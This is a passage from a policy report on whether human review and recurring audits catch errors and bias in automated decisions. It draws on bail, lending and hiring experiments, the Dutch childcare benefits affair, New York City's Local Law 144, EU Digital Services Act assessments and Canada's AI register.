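Putting the burden of proof on the agency is reasonable because it chooses the system and has the case files. But under Green's default, people decide alone until the agency provides the evidence, which could prolong bad human decisions. Reviews also serve purposes that experiments on accuracy don't measure. For example, a suspended courier may want to explain that their bicycle broke down, even if reviewers are no more accurate than the software on average. That is a good reason to keep the right to a review, but having this right does not make the system safe.

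### Experiments on bail, lending and hiring

Some of Green's evidence came from an earlier experiment. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on an online work platform to each predict whether 25 defendants released before trial would miss their court date or be arrested again. One group saw a short profile of each defendant, and the other also saw a risk score. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions.

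Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. They also used the score differently depending on race. Its upward influence on their predictions was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants, and they were 36.4% more likely to make a prediction higher than the score when the defendant was Black.

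The participants were laypeople, not judges, and the profile gave them almost no information that the score had not already used, so they had little chance to improve on the score. However, the profile stated the person's race, which the score did not use, so leaving race out of a score doesn't keep it out of the final decision.

In a later study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 other people who had done timed addition problems and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more problems or the person they lent to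 had repaid more.

In this experiment, 460 professionals chose without software. Another 474 received advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 received advice from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those without software favoured women over men. Those using the fair program showed no such preference, and those using the discriminatory program discriminated against women. The discriminatory program also led people to choose against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

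But even when the program graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either program, yet they earned no more than the group without software. The programs' weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger influence. Their 528 participants in the United States completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each one, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than from the other. The results for high-status jobs were:

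| Advice from the software | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the software's recommendations when the bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was extreme. The advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor. When the software recommended no white candidates for a high-status job, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than without advice. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations, similar to those in workplace bias training, seemed to rely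 about 13% less on stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The study's design probably explains much of the contrast with the European experiment. The CVs were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only four scenarios, too few to notice a pattern. A reviewer who checks one file at a time can therefore approve a discriminatory pattern without making an identifiable mistake in any one case. Somebody has to look at many decisions together to find the pattern.

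### When people improved the outcome

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters had looked for candidates over 27 months. For each job, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could start with this list or ignore it and search the database directly.

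Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A result of 1 means the rates are equal.

| How candidates were selected | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, without a recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter's choices from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter's own search, ignoring the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter's own search after looking at the list | 0.88 |
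| All choices by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

The candidates recruiters chose from the software's list were more balanced than the list itself, and those they then found through their own searches were the most balanced. Recruiters could add people the software had overlooked, which a reviewer who only approves or rejects a list cannot do. They were also responsible for the final selection, and Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from the search results.

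Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how difficult a job seemed, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. Equal rates also do not prove that recruiters chose the best candidates, and Jobindex does not know who was hired. But the data cover more than two years of real work, so they are a useful check on short online experiments.

People can also do well when they are able to verify what the software tells them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test of a tool for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when the person being sued does not respond. The tool cited material in the case documents for reviewers to check. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they worked 24% to 34% faster. Reviewers can read a cited contract to see whether it supports a claim,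 but a loan officer has no document that shows whether an applicant will repay.

Green acknowledges a case in which staff caught many errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave them some miscalculated scores, and they overrode many of these. They could compare the scores with what the caller had reported and with the family's records.

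Experience may help as well. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it and may have had no reason to look carefully. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, and the European professionals followed a discriminatory program even though accurate choices paid more. Still, results from online workers probably overstate how often a motivated expert would accept a wrong result.

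### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, staff looked at the files, but this did not protect families. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score each application for childcare benefit, and employees checked those with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

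Amnesty International reported in 2021 that employees could see that the model had given a family a high risk score, but received no information about why. A caseworker could not see whether nationality had raised the score, so they could not object to it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this report in their discussion of scandals involving automated decisions.

Much of the harm came from the rules that applied after selection. The authority could stop payments while it investigated, and it often asked parents for documents without explaining what was missing. It applied the law so strictly that it could demand back a whole year's benefit from parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019.

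These rules also made it hard for a caseworker to recognise a false alarm. Many families would have had a missing signature or a wrong number of hours in their file. A caseworker who found one could conclude that the model had rightly flagged the family, although files with low scores might have contained just as many mistakes. Even a caseworker who thought the family was honest had little room to reduce the claim.

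The model was only one cause of the affair. Staff on fraud teams also decided to pursue whole groups of parents for using a particular childcare agency, and more human involvement of that kind would not have protected anyone. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money from them, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

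Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Dutch caseworkers were in a similar position. To protect families, they would have needed the reasons for each score, some randomly chosen files for comparison, and permission to respond proportionately to small mistakes.

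### Why reviewers miss errors

The causes are worth separating because they need different remedies.

Automation bias can make people overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, according to a study cited by Green. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The problem is especially hard when software is usually right, because agreeing with it is then usually correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers from such a system and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult.

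Selective overriding is almost the opposite problem. Reviewers reject advice that conflicts with their own views. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen report that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell again. Some judges may have had good reasons to depart from the recommendations, since the tool did not consider everything a judge must weigh. But Green also cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the European experiment, participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with software as without it.

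Missing information limits even a careful and unbiased reviewer. If an applicant's recorded income is missing a zero and the loan officer sees only the record the software used, the officer will probably reach the same wrong result. An explanation of the score does not supply the correct income. Studies cited by Green found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. The effect may depend on what the explanation covers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, found a benefit from explanations about fairness.

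Workload affects whether people act on errors they could have found. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct them when a correction took extra effort. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The delivery platform's employee would face the same problem, because confirming a suspension took one click but rejecting it required a written explanation. Time pressure can also vary over the year. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible reason why the balance between women and men changed from month to month.

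Incentives can discourage people from correcting an error even if they have the time and information. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the bad loan, but if the officer confirms a wrongful refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody at the bank finds out. Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of their participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

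### Why the override rate is not enough

Regulators and managers often look at how many results reviewers change, because this number is easy to collect. But very different reviewers can produce the same number. In these invented examples, software refuses 1,000 loan applications and an officer reviews every refusal.

| Situation | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
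|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Officers who override at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Careful officers, accurate software | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Inattentive officers, poor software | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 190 |

The officers who override at random leave more wrong decisions than the software made on its own. The 1% rate is equally ambiguous, since no wrong decisions remain in one case and 190 remain in the other.

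Let *p* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrongful refusals that officers overturn, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn. Then:

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

wrong decisions after review = *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The lender knows how often officers overturn refusals, but not the share of refusals that are wrong (*p*), the share of wrong refusals that officers overturn (*c*), or the share of correct refusals that they overturn (*f*). Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. If 10% of refusals are wrong and officers overturn 60% of these, they must overturn fewer than 6.7% of the correct refusals for review to reduce errors. This calculation counts every error equally, although a wrongful refusal may harm an applicant much more than a bad loan harms the bank.

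Requiring a minimum override rate could make matters worse, because staff can meet a quota by overturning cases at random. Green cites guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. High agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that reviewers are careless. Green adds that an agency whose software needs frequent overrides should improve the software or stop using it.

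People who plan a new system often have to guess *c*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible mistakes in US food benefit cases before payment and a person checks them. The simulation assumes this person corrects 80% of the real errors they review. If the true figure were 40%, the same staff would correct half as many errors. An agency that relied on such a forecast would need to measure the figure with its own staff.

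### Testing and improving reviewers

A deployer can measure *c* and *f* by mixing test cases with known answers into the normal work. Airports do something similar when luggage scanners show security staff images of weapons that are not in the bag. The Dutch data protection regulator suggests inserting deliberately wrong results, but the lender would also need to insert correct ones. Otherwise, an officer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score.

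Testing officers on more cases gives a more precise estimate of how many errors they catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Reviewing 100 wrong and 100 correct refusals, at 20 minutes each and €40 an hour, would cost the lender about €2,700 in staff time.

Planted errors must resemble real ones. A missing zero is easier to spot than a score that slightly underrates people with irregular incomes, so a test of obvious mistakes would overstate how well officers catch errors. Planting many errors in one week could also make officers unusually watchful. It would be better to spread the cases over the year and to make sure that no test result reaches a real applicant.

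The lender could also train officers by showing them which planted errors they missed. But officers who have learned to recognise errors may still ignore them if each correction counts against the officer who makes it.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's result. Green considers this promising because some experiments found that making a preliminary decision improved how people used algorithmic advice. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives another reason to try it, since participants showed no racial preference until they saw biased recommendations. But deciding first is unlikely to be best for every task. The professionals in the European experiment were biased even without software, and at Jobindex, the recruiters who looked at the software's list first made the most balanced choices.

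It also takes time, because the reviewer has to work through the whole file. The lender could use it for a random tenth of its 1,500 borderline applications. A second officer would decide these 150 cases without seeing the score or the first officer's decision, which would take 50 hours and cost €2,000. The lender could then look more closely at the cases where the officers disagreed. Agreement would be less informative, because both officers might be missing the same fact or share the same prejudice.

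Logs are cheaper. A draft of Canada's federal rules would have departments record overrides and use the records to correct faults. Green suggests using such records to check whether reviewers treat racial groups differently. For example, a lender might find that officers overturn 8% of refusals for one group and 3% for another. The officers might be prejudiced, or the software might make more mistakes about the first group. To find out, somebody has to re-examine both overturned and confirmed refusals.

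A log should therefore record confirmations as well as overrides, with a short reason for each. In Allegheny County, staff have to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it easier to agree with the software than to override it, as do the rules for Polish job advisers.

Reviewers also need to learn from the results. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Joint Research Centre, EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For loans, the most important information is often missing, because the lender learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether refused ones would have. The lender could approve a small random sample of borderline refusals and see whether they repay. These loans would have to be small,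 because some borrowers would default, which would cost the lender money and could leave the borrowers in debt they can't afford.

In the Dutch affair, caseworkers could not see the reasons for a score or reduce an excessive claim, so tests and feedback would have done little to help the families. A deployer should check that reviewers have the information and authority to correct an error before measuring how often they do.

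## Do recurring assessments find and fix problems?

A recurring assessment can reveal patterns that reviewers of single cases miss, but a legal duty to assess can fail at four points. The deployer may never carry out the assessment, the assessment may miss the fault, or the deployer may find the fault and keep using the system unchanged. Even if the deployer changes the system, the people affected may be no better off.

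Few of these duties have applied for long enough to test. Most of the evidence comes from New York City's audits of hiring software, the EU's assessments of very large online platforms and Canada's federal impact assessments.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. The audit must be less than a year old, and the auditor must be independent, although the employer hires and pays them. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The department can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

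The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the software puts forward. The impact ratio is then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For example, suppose a program puts forward 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They also ask whether the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation here, but if only 50 men and 40 women had applied, it could easily have produced the same ratio.

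Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and can keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it. The city relied on publicity to improve the tools. In theory, job seekers would avoid employers with poor results, and employers would buy fairer tools.

The calculation can also miss bias in programs that score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but 18 of the top 20 are men. The published ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal rates, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, men are nine times as likely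 as women to get an interview.

The rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters made the software's lists more balanced. An audit of the software alone would have missed this, and it would also miss recruiters who make a list less balanced.

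### How many employers complied?

Four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and researchers then checked the students' findings. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

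This may not be widespread disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

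Suppose two employers buy the same program and combine its score with a test and an interview, using weights that outsiders can't see. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 32% and the others 34% each, so it does not have to commission an audit, even if the program's bias affects its applicants almost as much.

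An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no software, use software that the law does not cover, have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. The 14 employers with audits would represent 70% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 267 employers, but 7% if it covered 200.

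The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That last reply is evidence that the law changed what an employer did, but not that applicants benefited, because nobody measured how fairly the replacement process treated them.

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been that good, or some developers may have corrected their models before the audit, which would count as a success for the law. But *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

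Employers have a reason not to publish bad results. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a more expensive discrimination case. The study could not measure how many bad results stayed hidden, which would require collecting audits from the auditors, including audits that employers never published.

The audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios, because the rules let employers omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small groups can be misleading, but omitting them leaves groups such as Native American applicants with the least information about how a tool treats them.

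The study covered employers that recruit Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, so compliance may have differed in warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Some employers may still have been looking for an auditor in late 2023.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city enforced the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told city legislators that her department had not received a significant number of them (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources for enforcement when the law passed.

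A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone that the software needed an audit. The New York State Comptroller, who examines how public bodies perform, also found that complaints often failed to reach the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never got there, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

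The same audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, tested the quality of the department's checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

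These were potential violations, and some companies may have been able to justify them, but the gap between one and 17 is too large to ignore. The Comptroller's comparison covered only companies that had published something, so it leaves out employers that used software and published no audit.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for those employers. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, since the commissioner can issue subpoenas and the law doesn't require an investigation to start with a complaint.

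The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it is unlikely to find such evidence if it does not look for violations.

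The city's leadership has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, and some that do may discover they need an audit. It is too early to tell whether the city's new approach will lead companies to change their tools.

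### How a good average can hide bias

Even an honest audit of a hiring tool can miss discrimination if it combines results from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose software then either recommended them for a particular job or did not. Employers typically rejected applicants the software did not recommend.

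Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then calculated the ratio for each job. Among the 772 jobs with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the researchers tested hundreds of jobs. After they corrected for this, 10.6% of the jobs, or about 82, still failed.

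Bana explained the pattern to a trade magazine (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantage it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. These invented figures show how:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
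| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

A rejected finance applicant isn't helped if the software favors other people for warehouse jobs. Discrimination is also assessed separately for each job under US employment law, so an employer could publish an excellent overall ratio and still lose a discrimination case. New York City's rules allow averaging across jobs because they let employers that use the same supplier's model pool their data for the audit.

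The data end before Local Law 144 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law reduced discrimination. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, which could matter in court because an employer can sometimes justify unequal selection rates.

The study does show the value of outside access. The company had tried to remove bias from each model, and an earlier analysis by its own researchers, which used averages, had found no differences that would normally prompt an investigation. The outside researchers found the problem because they had the individual results and an agreement that gave the company no veto over their work. According to Dunham, about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward if the software had recommended these groups at the same rate as the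 most favoured one.

### Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal products and harm to fundamental rights or to children. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

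These assessments cover whole services. A social network might examine whether its software removes too many lawful posts in Maltese, but the assessment would not determine whether the network was right to suspend a particular Maltese user. That user has a separate right to complain, and the platform is not allowed to decide the complaint by automated means alone. Evidence from these platforms therefore applies to loan refusals or courier suspensions only by analogy.

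The law leaves much of the method to the platforms. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) note that the law does not settle which rights to prioritise or which indicators would reveal harm. They developed a decision tree in which assessors identify the part of the platform involved, the people affected and the right at stake, then work through a proportionality test. They refined it through workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. The tool could make a platform's reasoning easier to check, but they tested it on fictional scenarios, so it is unknown whether assessors using it would find more faults in a real platform.

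Platforms published the first round of reports in November 2024 and a second about a year later. A typical report lists risks, rates how likely and serious each one is, describes the platform's safeguards and rates the risk that remains. The public can therefore see which dangers the company recognises. But a coalition of civil society groups complained in March 2025 that the first reports concentrated on harmful content from users and included too little about the platforms' own design. The groups also found too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked.

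Ratings also make it difficult to compare one year with the next. If a platform lowers its rating of the risk to teenagers from "high" to "medium", fewer teenagers may be seeing harmful videos, or the staff may have become more optimistic. Outsiders could tell which if the platform published the same measurement every year, such as the share of teenagers' viewing time that goes to videos about extreme dieting.

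The independent audits add a second check. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that a positive opinion means full compliance, while a negative one requires the platform to correct the problems, document the corrections and undergo another evaluation. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the same duty to act on the auditor's recommendations. This goes further than New York City's law, which allows an employer to publish a bad result and take no further action.

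However, the overall opinion is a crude measure. Failing a single duty is enough for a negative opinion, so a platform with incomplete records of its adverts can receive the same opinion as one that ignored a serious risk to children. Auditors also struggle to judge the risk assessments themselves. They can easily confirm that a platform wrote an assessment and held the meetings it describes, but it is much harder to say that the platform should have rated a risk as "high". Sekwenz and colleagues warn that without shared standards, the credibility of audits depends on transparent tests and evidence.

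### What enforcement changed

TikTok is the clearest example of a service changing because of the duty to assess risks. In April 2024 it launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction among children, before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok paused the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

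The missing assessment gave the regulator a reason to step in early, without having to prove that the programme had harmed anyone. But the duty alone did not stop TikTok from launching the programme, and TikTok withdrew it only after the Commission threatened to act.

The Commission has also challenged assessments that platforms did carry out. In July 2025 it took the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission's mystery shoppers had found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could encourage compulsive use.

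A preliminary finding does not establish a violation, and the company has a chance to respond. Still, the Temu case shows how an outside test can expose a weak assessment that a regulator would have had little reason to doubt after reading only the company's report.

Another marketplace, AliExpress, made binding commitments in June 2025 to improve how it detects illegal products and traces sellers. The Commission also preliminarily found that the company had underestimated the risk of illegal products. The commitments changed what AliExpress has to do, but finding out whether customers now receive fewer dangerous products would require repeated test purchases.

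In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined X €120 million for misleading "verified account" signals, shortcomings in its archive of adverts and restrictions on researchers' access to data. None of these grounds was a poor risk assessment, but the archive and the researchers' access help outsiders check what a platform says about its risks, so enforcing these duties could improve later assessments.

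### Canada's assessments and the federal AI register

Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, federal departments must publish their impact assessments and keep them up to date. In November 2025, the government also published its first register of AI systems.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted features such as the type of user and developer, and coded the descriptions for what departments said about data, uncertainty, training and officers' discretion. They found few completed impact assessments, but did not give a number. They also cited a tracker at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had publicly available assessments.

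These figures have the same weakness as New York City's, because nobody knows how many of the tools needed an assessment. The directive does not cover every agency or every older system. About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, and many search documents, translate or summarise. A tool that finds passages in a legal database, for example, may never contribute to a decision about a member of the public. And 44% of the systems were still in development, so their departments may not yet have had to publish anything.

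The figures also do not show how often departments repeat their assessments. A department that has published only one version may have reviewed it and found nothing to change, or may have forgotten about it. Publishing the date and result of every review, including those that led to no changes, would let people tell which happened.

The register has gaps that matter for human control. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and most contain little about how the department trains its staff to interpret results or notice mistakes. For example, the border agency uses SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The program draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry has almost no information about how officers review its flags. A traveller cannot tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether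 it automatically leads to further checks.

Das and colleagues also could not find an entry in the register named Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa applications. The department may have described it differently or decided that it did not belong there. Either way, an applicant who looks up Chinook by name to learn how it works will not find it.

The study examined how departments describe their systems, not how the systems work. The register may omit an officer's excellent training, and a detailed entry could describe a bad system. The Canadian evidence therefore mostly shows whether information exists, not how many faults departments found during their assessments or how many they corrected.

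### Is it only paperwork?

| Outcome | New York City | Very large platforms | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment exists | For some employers, but the number that need one is unknown | Yes, every year | For few listed systems, but the number that need one is unknown |
| It finds a fault | Seldom in published audits | Reports name risks, but outsiders dispute some of the ratings | Unknown |
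| The system changes | One employer said it had stopped using such tools in the city | TikTok withdrew a programme and AliExpress made commitments, both under pressure from the regulator | Unknown |
| People fare better | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Critics can reasonably argue that these laws mostly produce documents, since the evidence gets thinner with each outcome in the table.

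Tools may still have improved without any public evidence of it. If a supplier raises a model's impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 before the audit, the public sees only the second figure. *Null Compliance* suggests that Local Law 144 is most likely to work indirectly, by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. To test this, researchers would need the ratios from before and after the law, preferably alongside those of similar employers outside the city.

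Research from other fields suggests that outside checks can change what companies do. In 2018, researchers showed that programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. When *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The researchers did not choose the companies at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap between the two groups, but publicity probably contributed to the improvement.

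Stronger evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

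The auditors in both groups had the same basic task, so the experiment suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the work. The experiment does not prove the same arrangement would improve hiring software. An inspector can remeasure a factory's smoke without its records, but recalculating an impact ratio requires the applicants' data.

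New York City could run a similar trial. It could assign auditors at random to some of the employers that already publish audits, pay the auditors from a common fund, and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original data. Comparing these employers with the rest over several years would show whether independent auditors find more bias and whether employers then reduce it. The trial would still miss employers that say the law does not apply to them, unless the city inspected a random sample of them too.

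## How do the prior test and the later duties fit together?

An independent auditor can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but whether that error rate is acceptable depends partly on what the deployer predicted before launch. To show that its automation is proportionate, a deployer has to estimate how often the software will be wrong, how many mistakes reviewers will catch, how well the alternatives would work and how much harm will remain. A recurring assessment can check these estimates. If the important ones prove wrong, the justification for the system fails, even if the deployer made them honestly.

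The CJEU made this connection in 2022, in a case about an EU law that has software screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the European Commission's own assessment found that the software was wrong about five of every six people it flagged. The judges still upheld the screening, within limits and with a manual check of each match. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges thought high false-positive rates could undermine the system's suitability and proportionality, and wanted regular reviews of whether the screening criteria were still strictly necessary. The system's suitability therefore depended on how well officers checked the matches, which nobody could measure until officers had been checking them for some time.

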